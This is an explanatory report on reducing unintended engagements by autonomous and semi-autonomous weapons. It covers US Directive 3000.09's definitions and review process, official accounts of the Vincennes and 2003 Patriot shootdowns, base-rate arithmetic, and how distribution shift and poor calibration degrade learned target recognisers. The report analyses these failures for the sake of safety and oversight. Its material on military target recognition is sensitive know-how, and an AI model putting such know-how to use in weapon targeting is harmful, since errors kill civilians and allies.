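# AI safety research for weapon systems: what it would have to cover to reduce unintended engagements

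## What counts as an unintended engagement

An unintended engagement is an attack that strikes people or objects the attacking side did not mean to strike. Armed forces have long known the problem as friendly fire, mistaken identity or excessive civilian harm. It concerns AI researchers because weapons increasingly rely on software to find, recognise and follow targets, and some can fire without a further human decision. Research that might make such attacks rarer ranges from image recognition and the design of operators' screens to the statistics of testing. All of it depends on what counts as an error. The most detailed public rules on this are American, and their terms are now used in the wider debate.

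The glossary of the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Directive 3000.09) officially defines an unintended engagement as force that hits people or things which the American commander or operator had not meant to attack. The directive took effect on 25 January 2023 and replaced a 2012 version.

The definition depends on what people intended to target, not on whether the weapon worked as designed. If a missile follows its programming and hits a friendly aircraft, the engagement is unintended. The definition does not include the terms "friendly fire" or "mistaken identity", but both fit its wording. A commander who knowingly orders an attack on a hospital may commit a war crime, but the hospital is still an intended target under this definition.

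Collateral damage (harm to people and property around a target) needs a second test because commanders often foresee some of it and attack anyway. It counts as an unintended engagement only at "unacceptable levels", and the department names three limits: the law of war, the rules of engagement (the orders that govern when troops may fire) and the commander's intent. The plainest reading is that the damage has to stay within all three. A commander may set a stricter limit than the law does, so the same damage could count as an unintended engagement in one operation but not in another.

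An engagement is harder to classify when a person approves a machine's mistake. Suppose software labels a farm truck as a missile launcher and an operator, trusting the label, orders the strike. The operator could be said to have intended to hit that object, or to have intended to hit a missile launcher and hit a truck instead. The directive has no rule for choosing between these readings, but the second fits better because the directive's list of causes of failure includes human error and faulty interfaces. The first would also make the term "unintended engagement" much less useful, since any recognition error would count as an intended attack once an operator approved it. To count unintended engagements, investigators therefore need a record of what the commander and the operator believed they were attacking, in addition to the weapon's logs.

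### Autonomous, supervised and semi-autonomous weapons

The US Department of Defense defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, after someone has switched it on, can select targets and attack them "without further intervention by an operator". Selecting a target means identifying a particular thing or group of things for attack. The Israeli Harpy drone has been able to detect, attack and destroy enemy radar transmitters since the early 1990s, which makes it arguably autonomous under this definition, according to *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026), an article in the online security law journal Just Security.

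An operator-supervised weapon is an autonomous weapon that picks and attacks targets by itself but is designed to let an operator step in and end the engagement "before unacceptable levels of damage occur". The automatic guns that warships carry against incoming missiles are a familiar example when the crew lets them fire unaided and stands ready to stop them.

A semi-autonomous weapon is meant to attack only the individual targets or specific target groups that an operator has chosen. AeroVironment's Switchblade 600 is a loitering munition, a small armed drone that can circle before it dives. Operators largely piloted earlier versions and gave up control only for the final dive, when the guidance system could pursue the chosen target even if the data link failed.

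Even so, software in these weapons may search for possible targets, identify and track them, point them out to the operator, rank the chosen ones and time the shot. The category also includes "fire and forget" missiles that lock on after launch. For these missiles, the department relies on tactics and procedures to make it as likely as possible that the seeker has only the chosen targets in view when it switches on. This reduces the chance of an unintended engagement but does not rule one out, even though a human chose the targets.

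Whether a weapon counts as autonomous or semi-autonomous depends on its intended use as much as its engineering. Anduril's Altius drones can carry out a whole mission on their own, and the company has marketed them with an "operator on the loop", meaning a supervisor who can intervene. But Just Security cites a 2023 interview with Anduril's chief executive in which an operator had to make the final decision to attack or abort. The drones could therefore count as autonomous, but they reportedly operate as semi-autonomous weapons, both by design and by standing procedure.

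Whether an engagement is unintended depends largely on the meaning of "specific target group". The department's examples are one flight of enemy aircraft, one formation of tanks or one flotilla of ships. Just Security infers from these examples that a category such as "any armored vehicle" may be too broad, and the glossary confirms this by excluding both general classes of targets and particular models of tank. It remains unclear how long a group lasts. In Just Security's example, a brigade sends a drone swarm at a tank formation that aerial scouts saw twenty minutes earlier, but the tanks scatter to find cover before the drones arrive. If the drones then search the area for single tanks, they may find vehicles that never belonged to the formation. An investigator would have to determine whether the operator chose those vehicles before deciding whether an attack on them was unintended.

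### Failure, and how much of it to accept

The directive's definition of "failure" covers more than engaging the wrong target. It includes any actual or apparent loss of intended function, and any inability to perform as the system's makers and users intended. For example, a gun that jams and never fires has failed, even though it hasn't engaged anything.

The Department of Defense gives an open-ended list of causes. It includes human error, faulty operator-machine interaction, malfunctions, degraded communications and coding errors. It also includes enemy actions, namely cyberattacks, supply chain infiltration, jamming (drowning signals in noise), spoofing (feeding the system counterfeit signals), decoys and other countermeasures. The last entry is "unanticipated situations on the battlefield".

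Civilian engineers often treat accidental breakdowns as a safety matter and deliberate attacks as a security matter. The department counts both as failures, so a weapon misled by a decoy has failed even if every part of it worked. Its list has no separate entry for the errors of trained models. A recogniser trained on examples can mistake a bus for a troop carrier without any malfunction or coding error. Such a mistake presumably comes under the general words about not performing as intended, or under unanticipated situations if the scene was unlike anything in the training data.

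Developers have to minimise the probability and consequences of failure, which the glossary defines as reducing unintended engagements "to acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives". They need not reach the lowest possible risk "by never engaging targets", since a weapon that never fires has no military value. If engineers require more certainty before a weapon fires, it will hit fewer wrong targets but let more real ones go. People may also die if a ship's gun fails to stop a missile, so even someone who cared only about casualties would not always choose the strictest setting. Better sensors and recognition improve this tradeoff, but how much certainty to require is for commanders and officials to decide.

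The probability of an unintended engagement is also separate from its consequences. An error rate that is tolerable for a small interceptor over open sea could be intolerable for a large warhead over a town. The directive ties the standard of testing to the potential consequences of an unintended engagement.

### Testing, and a threshold without a number

The department relies on verification and validation (V&V) and on test and evaluation (T&E) to show that a risk is acceptable. The directive uses both terms without defining them. In common engineering usage, verification checks whether a system meets its specification, and validation checks whether it does what its users need. A target recogniser whose specification calls for 95 per cent accuracy on a set of photographs could pass verification and still fail validation if the photographs show desert in summer and the army that wants it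 fights in snow. T&E includes trials during development, later trials under realistic operational conditions, and the judgement that evaluators draw from both.

Autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons must both go through this testing, however they are procured. The aim is "sufficient confidence" that they will work as expected, including against "adaptive adversaries taking realistic and practicable countermeasures". Testers must analyse unanticipated emergent behaviour and run repeated cyber tests. If a weapon contains AI, they must confirm that engineers can quickly reprogram its algorithms on new data. Any change made after the first operational trials must be tested to make sure it has not degraded critical safety features. A change in how the system moves between operating states may require retesting the whole system. The service that owns the weapon must also monitor it for changes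 in its design or surroundings that require more tests.

Some projects may not fulfill that last duty in practice. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), the audit agency of the US Congress, surveyed ten officials on ten Pentagon AI projects, and three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their systems after deployment, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). The comparison is loose because the ten projects included surveillance and decision tools as well as weapons, some were at an early stage, and the GAO judged them against a 2021 memo on responsible AI, which its review director distinguished from a binding instruction.

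The directive gives no figure for an acceptable rate of unintended engagements. It makes the Under Secretary of Defense for Research and Engineering responsible for overseeing "the establishment of minimum thresholds of risk and reliability", but lists this among research priorities, alongside new methods of verification, validation, testing and evaluation, which suggests that the drafters thought the thresholds still had to be worked out. The under secretary must also ensure that every part of a weapon that is not AI has concrete, testable requirements. For AI, the under secretary and the department's Chief Digital and AI Officer must together turn a set of ethical principles into testable requirements. Two of these principles are especially relevant to preventing attacks on the wrong targets: AI should be reliable within well-defined uses, and people should be able to disengage or deactivate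 a system that behaves in unintended ways.

Because the policy leaves the number out, a developer has no definite target to design towards, and an outsider cannot tell how good a weapon had to be to pass. The omission is defensible, since one rate could hardly suit both a ship's gun and a drone that hunts tanks. Showing by test that a weapon meets a given rate is a further problem, and that work cannot begin until somebody has specified the rate.

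### Who must approve a weapon, and who need not ask

The directive requires three senior officials to approve most new autonomous weapons twice, but it does not ban any class of them outright. The Under Secretary for Policy, the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering, and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff give the first approval before formal development, which begins when a programme leaves early design. The second approval comes before fielding, which includes putting a prototype into operational use. For that approval, the Under Secretary for Acquisition and Sustainment replaces the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering.

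At the first review, the officials examine designs and plans. The weapon must let people exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". This phrase has no agreed definition, and according to Just Security, American diplomats called it deliberately vague in 2016 because the right level varies with the setting. The weapon must complete its engagements within the time and area its commander intended. If it cannot, it must break off or get an operator's input. Its design and planned use must account for risks to non-targets. The officials also look for protection against failure, tampering and cyber attack, a plan for realistic tests, and a preliminary legal review.

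By the second review, testers must have assessed the weapon's reliability under realistic conditions, including enemy action, and shown that engineers can reprogram it fast enough to correct unintended behaviour that appears in service. Operators must also have adequate training, an interface they can readily understand, and clear procedures for switching functions on and off. A monitoring regime must be in place, and lawyers must have finished their legal review.

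Four kinds of weapon skip the senior review:

- semi-autonomous weapons that have no autonomous mode;
- operator-supervised weapons that defend crewed platforms, or installations with people in them, against urgent or massed attacks, and that fire only at materiel (equipment, as opposed to people);
- operator-supervised weapons that defend deployed uncrewed vehicles or vessels, again by firing only at materiel;
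- autonomous weapons that apply non-lethal, non-kinetic force to materiel.

An autonomous weapon that selects people as targets therefore always needs the review. Exempt weapons must still undergo full verification and validation and full test and evaluation, and field commanders may not use or modify them for purposes outside the exemption without specific approval. An approved weapon needs a new review if its algorithms, missions, operating environment, targets or expected enemy countermeasures change substantially.

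In cases of urgent military need, any of the four reviewing officials may ask the Deputy Secretary of Defense for a waiver. The waiver clause covers the two approvals and the checks that go with them. It does not mention the separate section on verification and validation and test and evaluation, so those duties appear to still apply, but the senior reviewers would no longer have to confirm that anyone had carried them out.

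The directive also excludes mines, cyber capabilities, unguided munitions and any system that is not a weapon system. That last exclusion appears to cover software that only proposes targets to a staff officer, even though its mistakes can also lead to a strike on the wrong target.

### The update that President Trump ordered

In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), President Trump gave the Secretary of War, the administration's title for the Secretary of Defense, 90 days to issue a revised directive and required a review every year. The memorandum is dated 5 June 2026, according to the privacy advocacy group EPIC's notice *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), so the 90 days ended on 3 September.

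The memorandum requires agencies to eliminate "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", but also to make sure that their AI is "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable". It does not use the term "unintended engagement", but its definition of robustness is demanding, since a robust system must maintain its performance even "outside intended operating conditions". It also gave officials 120 days to submit standard methods for testing, evaluating, verifying and validating national-security AI.

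The Pentagon's doctrine on choosing targets, revised in April 2026, also points towards more autonomy. It refers to future "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", according to *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that the department's AI does "not autonomously select or strike targets". If weapons came to work this way, some that now count as semi-autonomous would become operator-supervised, and those outside the defensive exemptions would need the senior review.

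No published revision of Directive 3000.09 had been reported by early December 2026, three months after the deadline. The definitions, duties and exemptions above come from the January 2023 text.

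## How past unintended engagements happened

Official inquiries have published fairly detailed accounts of three unintended engagements by highly automated weapons. In 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American crews of Patriot, a land-based missile system, shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), a policy report from Americans for Responsible Innovation, counts both Patriot and Aegis, the Vincennes's combat system, among weapons that have had autonomous functions for decades.

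Aegis had correct data on the airliner, but the crew misreported it. With Patriot, the error began in the software, which classified friendly aircraft as missiles, and the crews believed the classification.

### Iran Air Flight 655

At 06:43 GMT on 3 July 1988, the USS Vincennes opened fire on Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz, according to the Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988), the report of an inquiry under Rear Admiral William Fogarty. Four minutes later, Flight 655 took off for Dubai from Bandar Abbas, an airfield that airlines shared with the Iranian military. The airliner was 27 minutes late and had some 290 people on board. The Vincennes was still fighting the gunboats when its radar detected the aircraft 47 nautical miles away and closing, and an operator labelled it an unknown aircraft, "assumed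 enemy". Iran had recently moved F-14 fighters to Bandar Abbas, and the radar operators had no way to tell a large aircraft from a small one.

The ship could also query the aircraft by radio using identification friend or foe (IFF) equipment, which sends a signal that an aircraft's transponder answers with a code. Any aircraft can answer in Mode III, and Flight 655 did so throughout. Mode II is military, and American intelligence had linked one Mode II code to Iranian F-14s. The ship's identification supervisor saw that code on his indicator and announced a possible F-14.

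Fogarty's team worked out how this probably happened. The supervisor had selected the airliner on his screen as it left Bandar Abbas and kept it selected for almost 90 seconds. The airliner's symbol moved towards the ship, but the indicator kept accepting replies from around the airfield because an operator had to move its coverage area by hand. Atmospheric conditions were carrying signals unusually far that day, so the code could have come from a military aircraft on the ground. The ship's main computer never linked a Mode II code to the airliner.

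The F-14 label spread through the ship's combat information centre, and an operator added it to the shared displays. At 06:51 the crew told the task force commander that they intended to fire at 20 miles unless the aircraft turned away. He agreed but told them to warn the aircraft first. One man jumped up and told the captain, William Rogers, that it might be a commercial flight, and Rogers raised a hand to acknowledge him. A sailor checked the airline timetable and found no such flight. Cox (2018), in *The Fog of War*, a Navy history of the incident, blames the sailor's failure to find it on the dark room, a difference in time zones and the flight's late departure.

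No one answered the warnings. Some were addressed to an "Iranian fighter", and according to Cox, none were sent on air traffic control frequencies. Fogarty's team thought the pilot was probably not listening to the civilian distress channel because he was busy with his climb.

Rogers let the aircraft pass the 20-mile mark without firing. Crew members then began to report that it was descending and speeding up, but the ship's data tapes show that it climbed steadily through 11,000 and 12,000 feet at about 380 knots. The large displays could not show live altitude, which appeared only as a figure on individual consoles. The officer who advised Rogers on air threats passed on the reports without checking his own console. Rogers turned the firing key at about 06:54, and two missiles hit the airliner at 13,500 feet. He had known of the possible threat for about three minutes and forty seconds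 when he decided to fire.

Investigators and historians still disagree about what caused the reports of a descent. Fogarty suggested that an operator either misread his console or read out the range, which his listeners mistook for altitude. Navy medical staff proposed an underlying cause, "scenario fulfillment", in which a person under stress unconsciously distorts new data to fit the attack he expects.

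Cox blames a change in track numbers. The Vincennes first listed the airliner as track 4474, but the computer then switched it to 4131, the number the frigate USS Sides was using, and reassigned 4474 to an American jet descending towards its carrier. On this account, when Rogers asked about 4474, he received a correct report about the jet instead of the airliner.

The inquiry's timeline gives Cox's version some support. At 06:52 a console operator briefly selected track 4474, a number by then assigned to an aircraft 110 miles away flying at 448 knots. One crew member later remembered the airliner at 445 knots and another at 450, although it never flew much faster than 385. But the timeline does not show whether the distant aircraft was descending, and the operator who selected it was not the one whose altitude reports reached Rogers's adviser. The choice between the two explanations matters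 to engineers because they call for different fixes. Better displays and training would help a crew that distorts data under stress, while a reused track number is a software design fault that could mislead even a calm crew.

The Department of Defense inquiry found that Aegis worked as designed and that Rogers might not have fired had he relied on its data alone, but this doesn't rule out flaws in the design. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, noted in his endorsement that nobody had ever advertised Aegis as able to identify types of aircraft. He also doubted that the altitude reports had been decisive, since a fighter at 13,000 feet could still have attacked. General George Crist, who headed the command responsible for the region, thought the last report might have been pivotal. Crowe nevertheless wanted the system redesigned so that the large displays showed whether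 an aircraft was climbing or descending and captains had some way to separate crucial information from the rest.

The captain of the frigate Sides correctly judged the aircraft harmless, partly because his ship had picked up no fighter radar from it. According to Cox, he assumed that the Vincennes had better information and did not share his assessment.

### The Tornado

Patriot batteries went to Iraq and Kuwait in 2003 to stop ballistic missiles. They could also defend themselves against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on a radar's signal. Late on 22 March, one battery mistook a Royal Air Force Tornado for such a missile, according to the Ministry of Defence's summary of the British inquiry, *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004).

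The Tornado was returning from a mission over Iraq and had just begun descending towards its base in Kuwait. Patriot's computer classifies hostile missiles by their flight profile and other characteristics, including the lack of an IFF reply, and the descending jet met these criteria. A symbol on the Patriot crew's radar screen marked it as an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them. They queried it by IFF and got no reply. They had about a minute to decide whether to fire. They fired, and their missile killed the Tornado's pilot and navigator.

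The inquiry found that the computer's criteria for identifying anti-radiation missiles were much too broad. Engineers had based them on the many such missiles available around the world, when the battery needed only to recognise the ones Iraq might fire. The crew's training was also too generic, and it neglected false alarms. Patriot crews learned to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. If this crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But if the symbol had been correct, waiting could have killed the Patriot crew.

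Several safeguards outside the computer also failed. The Tornado's IFF was faulty, most likely because of a power failure that the cockpit instruments might not have shown. Ground crew had checked it before the engines started, but nobody confirmed that it was replying after take-off. The battery could query aircraft in Mode 4, which is encrypted, but it had not loaded the codes for Mode 1, which every coalition aircraft used. The inquiry counted the missing codes as a contributory factor, but they may have mattered less than that suggests, because a power failure would presumably have disabled both modes.

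The battery also had no wider picture of the aircraft around it, because its communications equipment was still on its way from the United States and it could reach headquarters only through a radio relay with a neighbouring battery. The planners who set the Tornado's return route had not accounted for the Patriots' positions. An official American report, *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004), likewise attributes the misidentification to the aircraft's IFF and records that the investigators found no negligence.

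### The F/A-18

After the loss of the Tornado, commanders had batteries put their launchers on standby. The computers could stay in automatic mode, but a launcher could not fire until someone returned it to ready, which gave crews time to check the target again. According to *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017), this safeguard contributed to the next shootdown. John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory, had worked on Patriot since the late 1970s and examined both incidents for the Army.

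On 2 April 2003, two F/A-18s were flying back to their carrier from central Iraq. In Hawley's account, a Patriot system displayed a false ballistic missile track, which investigators later attributed to electromagnetic interference between radars. The officer in charge at battalion headquarters wanted to prepare for an engagement and ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." But the batteries below him were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, which he either did not know or forgot under pressure, so the first available launcher engaged as soon as it was ready. The engagement killed Lieutenant Nathan White, the pilot of one of the F/A-18s.

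*Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (Washington Post, 2004) describes a US Central Command summary that gives a different account. One battery mistook the jet for an Iraqi missile and told headquarters, which also marked it as a missile. A second battery then reached the same conclusion, and each one's report made the others more confident. Headquarters ordered the launch of two missiles. In this account, people decided to fire at something they had misidentified, rather than misunderstanding an order.

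Hawley's version explains how a safeguard meant to slow the crews down failed to do so, but Central Command's summary does not explain how anyone could confuse a jet with a much faster missile. The two accounts may describe different parts of one chain of events, since a headquarters convinced that a missile was coming would have had good reason to ready its launchers. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, cautioned that there was often too little data to determine exact causes in the Patriot incidents.

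On either account, agreement between the batteries was weak evidence. Two crews who use the same software, work in the same radar interference and hear each other's reports can easily make the same mistake.

### Few enemies among many friends

The Defense Science Board found that Patriot engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas it was defending, with eight successes and one probable success. The problem was that coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties in the same thirty days, more than 4,000 for each of those missiles.

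At such a ratio, even a very accurate classifier produces a list of targets that includes many friendly aircraft. If the software mistook only one friendly sortie in 10,000 for a missile, 41,000 sorties would produce about four false alarms alongside nine real missiles, so nearly a third of the alarms would be friendly aircraft. Patriot actually shot down two friendly aircraft in 41,000 sorties, or about one in 20,000. Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, calculated that these made up 18 per cent of the 11 engagements by American batteries. Quoting only one of these rates can make the weapon look either very safe or alarming. The rate per aircraft that came within a battery's view would be more useful, but the board's public summary does not give it.

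IFF should have ruled out most of the friendly aircraft as targets, but the board found that Mode 4 had performed very poorly. Many training exercises had already shown this, yet the problem had never received enough support for a lasting fix. The Army also had results from a series of operational tests showing that Patriot misclassified aircraft. Hawley found that software upgrades did not fully fix the problem and that operators' training did not include warnings about it.

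Engineers adapted the logic of Patriot's automatic mode from Safeguard, a system built to intercept nuclear missiles at the edge of space, where there would be few friendly aircraft to hit. Hawley's early studies found the logic too "brittle" for Patriot's more crowded airspace, meaning it could not reliably handle unusual or ambiguous cases. The Army at first instructed crews not to use automatic mode, but the mode's apparent success against Iraqi Scud missiles in 1991 led to its acceptance. After that war, Patriot was used mainly against ballistic missiles.

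Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) reports a briefing in which the Army admitted that officers had trained mainly against ballistic missiles for twelve years, and that some of the skills they needed to track aircraft had weakened. Hawley also found automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other evidence should raise doubts. He put most of the blame on designers, trainers and commanders, because the operators had largely done what the Army had taught them.

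*Machine Failing* (2024) traces the Vincennes and Patriot incidents partly to flaws in how the military buys and develops software. It adds a third case, the 2017 collision between the destroyer USS John McCain and an oil tanker. The Navy at first blamed the crew, but later investigations found problems with the ship's navigation software.

### Two events of 2026

Kuwait acknowledged a friendly-fire incident in 2026 whose cause was still under investigation. New Lines Magazine's *A Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait Points to the Peril of AI* reported that most observers suspected a Patriot battery under Kuwaiti control, while anonymous sources had told the Wall Street Journal that a Kuwaiti F/A-18 was responsible. The headline links the incident to AI, but these facts don't establish that link. Even if a Patriot fired, the cause could be a failed transponder, a missing code or a misunderstood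 order, all of which have happened before without any learned software.

The strike on a school in Minab, Iran, in the same year requires even more care to classify. A weapon can hit a school because someone used an old map, typed the wrong coordinates, misread an image or aimed at a building next door. Software may contribute to any of these errors or to none. To call Minab an AI failure, investigators would have to show that an AI system proposed or endorsed the target, that its output was wrong, and that the people who approved the strike relied on it. Proof that a force uses AI in its planning would not be enough. Unless an inquiry publishes these findings, the strike is neither a confirmed AI error nor evidence that AI played no part.

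### The missing machine-learning case

No confirmed public case appears to exist in which a machine-learning component caused an unintended engagement, though some catalogues give a different impression. For example, the AI Incident Database's *Patriot Missile System Misclassified US Navy Aircraft, Killing Pilot* lists the 2003 F/A-18 shootdown as an AI incident and wrongly attributes the Army's Patriot system to the Navy. No official account attributes the shootdown to a model trained on data, so it counts as an AI incident only if "AI" covers any software that classifies targets.

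The lack of a public case involving learned components is weak evidence that they are safe. Few weapons that depend on them are known to have been in service for long, so there has been little opportunity for a public failure. Militaries also keep some of what happens secret. The Defense Science Board's full report on Patriot is classified, as are the Army's inquiries, from which Hawley could quote only fragments. Central Command took more than twenty months to release its summary on the F/A-18. According to Cox, the public version of Fogarty's report at first left out that the Vincennes had entered Iranian waters.

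Directive 3000.09 requires the armed services to monitor their weapons, but not to publish the causes of unintended engagements. The cases that become public are therefore a skewed sample. The three best-documented ones killed airline passengers or allied aircrew, whose governments and families could press for answers. All three also involved air defence, where radars and computers keep good records. These cases are of little use for estimating how often a drone might mistake a farm truck for a missile launcher.

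### Whether old failures predict new ones

Much of what went wrong had little to do with how the software recognised targets. A better classifier would not have repaired the Tornado's transponder, supplied the battery's missing communications equipment or put the airliner's altitude on the large displays. Any future weapon that relies on IFF, shared tracks and a hurried operator will have similar problems, whether engineers wrote its rules by hand or trained a model. It will also operate among far more friends than enemies, so even a low error rate can mean that many of the targets it identifies as hostile are friendly.

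Americans for Responsible Innovation argues that brittleness, opacity and vulnerability to adversaries are "upstream design problems, not operator problems", because the conditions for oversight are largely set by the time a system is fielded. Patriot's history supports the claim that these are design problems. But the Tornado inquiry also faulted training, rules of engagement and airspace planning, all of which officials can change after a weapon enters service.

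The comparison with older systems is weakest for recognition errors. British investigators could examine Patriot's classification criteria, see that they were too broad and recommend narrower ones, but a trained model has no such list to examine. It may respond to features that no engineer chose, and retraining it to correct one error can introduce another. It might handle ordinary ambiguity better than Patriot did and still fail on a scene that a simple rule would have classified correctly. The 2003 shootdowns therefore provide little evidence of how often a learned recogniser will be wrong, or on which objects, but they better show how the people who are supposed to catch a wrong answer can miss it.

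The table applies the Pentagon's list of failure causes to the three documented cases. The last column is a judgement about what might have helped, which no inquiry tested.

| Case | Causes of failure | Research that might have prevented it |
|---|---|---|
| Iran Air 655, 1988 | Human error under stress; an IFF reply matched to the wrong aircraft; displays without live altitude | Interfaces that show trends and flag conflicts between spoken reports and sensor data; better matching of replies to tracks |
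| Tornado, 2003 | Overly broad classification criteria; IFF malfunction; degraded communications; training that discouraged doubt | Recognition tested on local air traffic; software that withholds a classification when evidence is missing; detection of silent IFF faults |
| F/A-18, 2003 | False missile track; reports that were not independent; a possible misunderstanding of automatic mode | Detection of radar interference; methods that discount shared errors; a separate firing control that "ready" cannot trigger |

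## Recognising targets in conditions the system was not trained for

Patriot's engineers wrote its classification criteria by hand. To build a learned recogniser, engineers instead collect thousands of labelled images and run a training program that adjusts a neural network's internal numbers until its outputs match the labels. The network can then sort objects that nobody could describe in a list of rules. But its makers know its accuracy only for conditions like those in their test images, and wartime conditions may be quite different.

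### From an image to a label and a score

A recogniser usually works in two stages. A detector searches a photograph, infrared frame or radar image and draws boxes around possible vehicles or people. A classifier then labels what is in each box. Some networks do both at once.

*ShiftGuard* (2026), a paper on image classifiers that can decline to answer, describes the standard form of the second stage. The network reduces an image to a list of features (512 numbers in this case) and uses them to compute a raw score for each class it knows. The class with the highest score becomes the label. The softmax formula turns the raw scores into shares that add up to one by dividing the exponential of each score by the sum of all the exponentials. If a vehicle gets raw scores of 5 for tank, 2 for truck and 1 for bus, its share for tank is 148 / (148 + 7.4 + 2.7), or about 94 per cent. Engineers usually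 call the highest share the confidence.

The network's score for "tank" measures how well the object fits that class relative to the other classes the network knows, so it is not necessarily the probability that the object is a tank. The scores must add up to one even for a combine harvester, which is not among those classes. If the harvester's features resemble a tank's more than a truck's or a bus's, the network could label it a tank with a score of 94 per cent.

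### How accurate a recogniser has to be

Suppose a drone searches an area containing 10,000 objects, of which 100 are valid targets. Its recogniser detects 99 per cent of the targets and wrongly flags 1 per cent of everything else. That gives 99 correct detections and 99 false alarms from the other 9,900 objects. If the weapon attacked everything the recogniser flagged, half of its engagements would be wrong.

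In general, if d is the detection rate, f the false-alarm rate, T the number of targets and N the number of other objects, the share of engagements that are wrong is fN / (fN + dT). For that share to fall to 1 in 100 here, the recogniser could make only one false alarm for its 99 correct detections, a false-alarm rate of about 1 in 9,900. A better detection rate would hardly help, because even a recogniser that found all 100 targets would still produce 99 false alarms.

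The result also depends heavily on where the weapon searches. If half of the 10,000 objects were targets, the original recogniser would produce 4,950 correct detections and 50 false alarms, which already meets the 1-in-100 standard. Confining the search to a place where scouts have just seen a tank column can therefore reduce the share of detections that are false alarms as much as years of work on the recogniser.

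### What distribution shift does to accuracy

The calculation above assumes that the recogniser performs as well in the field as it did in testing. Its performance often worsens under distribution shift, a difference between the training data and the data it receives in use. The most studied kind is covariate shift, in which the inputs change but the rule for labelling them stays the same. A tank in snow, under a new type of netting or seen from a steeper angle is still a tank, but the recogniser may have learned to rely on an outline or a shadow that the change has removed. Its confidence scores can stay high because ordinary training does not force them down for images unlike those it has seen.

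Civilian vehicles put to military use cause a different problem, because the correct label changes but the vehicle may look the same. A pickup truck that carried vegetables last month may carry ammunition today. Training on more pictures of pickups will not help unless the new use leaves some visible sign.

Radar images are especially sensitive to such changes. Synthetic aperture radar (SAR) builds a picture from echoes collected along a flight path, so it works at night and through cloud. But the statistics of the images shift with the sensor, resolution and viewing angle, according to the survey *Fifty Years of SAR Automatic Target Recognition* (2025). To measure the effect, Liu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *ATRNet-STAR*, flew a radar drone over 40 types of civilian vehicle, collected 194,324 images and tested ten classifiers on them. The table gives the best result for each kind of change.

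| Training images | Test images | Best accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| All scenes and angles | Same mix of conditions | 96.4% |
| One radar band | A different band | 89.2% |
| One polarisation of the radar wave | Other polarisations | 84.6% |
| Radar looking down at 15° | 30°, 45° and 60° | 43.1% |
| Sandstone and bare soil | City, factory and woodland | 33.6% |
| Vehicles facing within a 60° range | The other 300° | 29.0% |

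The classifier that scored 96.4 per cent under matched conditions scored 19.5 per cent in the new scenes. In woodland it scored 2.7 per cent, hardly better than guessing at random among 40 labels. A smaller training set explains only part of the drop, since the same classifier scored 85.2 per cent when trained on a similar number of images from mixed conditions.

These tests are severe because they train the recogniser at a single viewing angle, which engineers building a weapon would avoid if they could, and because they score confusion between two small cars as a complete failure. A recogniser that only had to tell tanks from cars would presumably make fewer serious mistakes. The tests were easier in other respects, since the vehicles stood apart from each other and nobody was trying to hide them.

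Camouflage lowers accuracy in ordinary photographs too. Stein, Eker and colleagues (2026), in *Domain shift-robust object detection with GenAI image editing*, trained a detector on 360 pictures of uncamouflaged military vehicles. It scored 86.6 on uncamouflaged vehicles and 56.8 on camouflaged ones, on a scale from 0 to 100 that combines finding, locating and naming each vehicle. The camouflaged test set had only 303 images, mostly close-ups from the ground in which a person could plainly see the vehicle. The detector's main difficulty was telling similar vehicles apart. It might also fail to find camouflaged vehicles in images taken from a drone at altitude.

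Less information is public about systems in service. Air Force Times reported in 2026 that Maven, the Pentagon's AI targeting platform, identified objects correctly about 60 per cent of the time, and less than 30 per cent in bad weather or poor visibility. Human analysts were correct 84 per cent of the time overall. These figures are second-hand, from Pentagon data that Bloomberg published in 2024, and Maven may have improved since.

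### Calibration

A recogniser is well calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that it is right about 90 per cent of the time when its confidence is 90 per cent. To check this, engineers group test cases by confidence and compare each group's average confidence with its accuracy. The average gap, weighted by the number of cases in each group, is called the expected calibration error.

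The best-known military example of bad calibration is an Air Force test from 2021. *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*, a Defense One article, reports that the experimental recogniser first received data from a sensor looking for a single missile at an oblique angle, then from another sensor looking for several missiles from almost directly above. Major General Daniel Simpson said it was right perhaps 25 per cent of the time but 90 per cent confident. The account comes from an official's remarks and doesn't give the number of test images, so it is weak evidence about current systems. It does illustrate why calibration matters, because users would have had good reason to ignore the recogniser if it had reported 25 per cent confidence.

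The simplest repair, temperature scaling, divides all the raw scores by one constant before softmax. Dividing the earlier scores of 5, 2 and 1 by two lowers the confidence in "tank" from 94 to 74 per cent without changing the label. Engineers choose the constant that works best on images they kept out of training. If those images resemble the training set, the constant may be wrong for a new theatre. More elaborate methods have the same weakness. *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth* (2026) cites work by Ovadia and colleagues in which several popular methods, including averaging the outputs of separately trained networks, became much less well calibrated under distribution shift.

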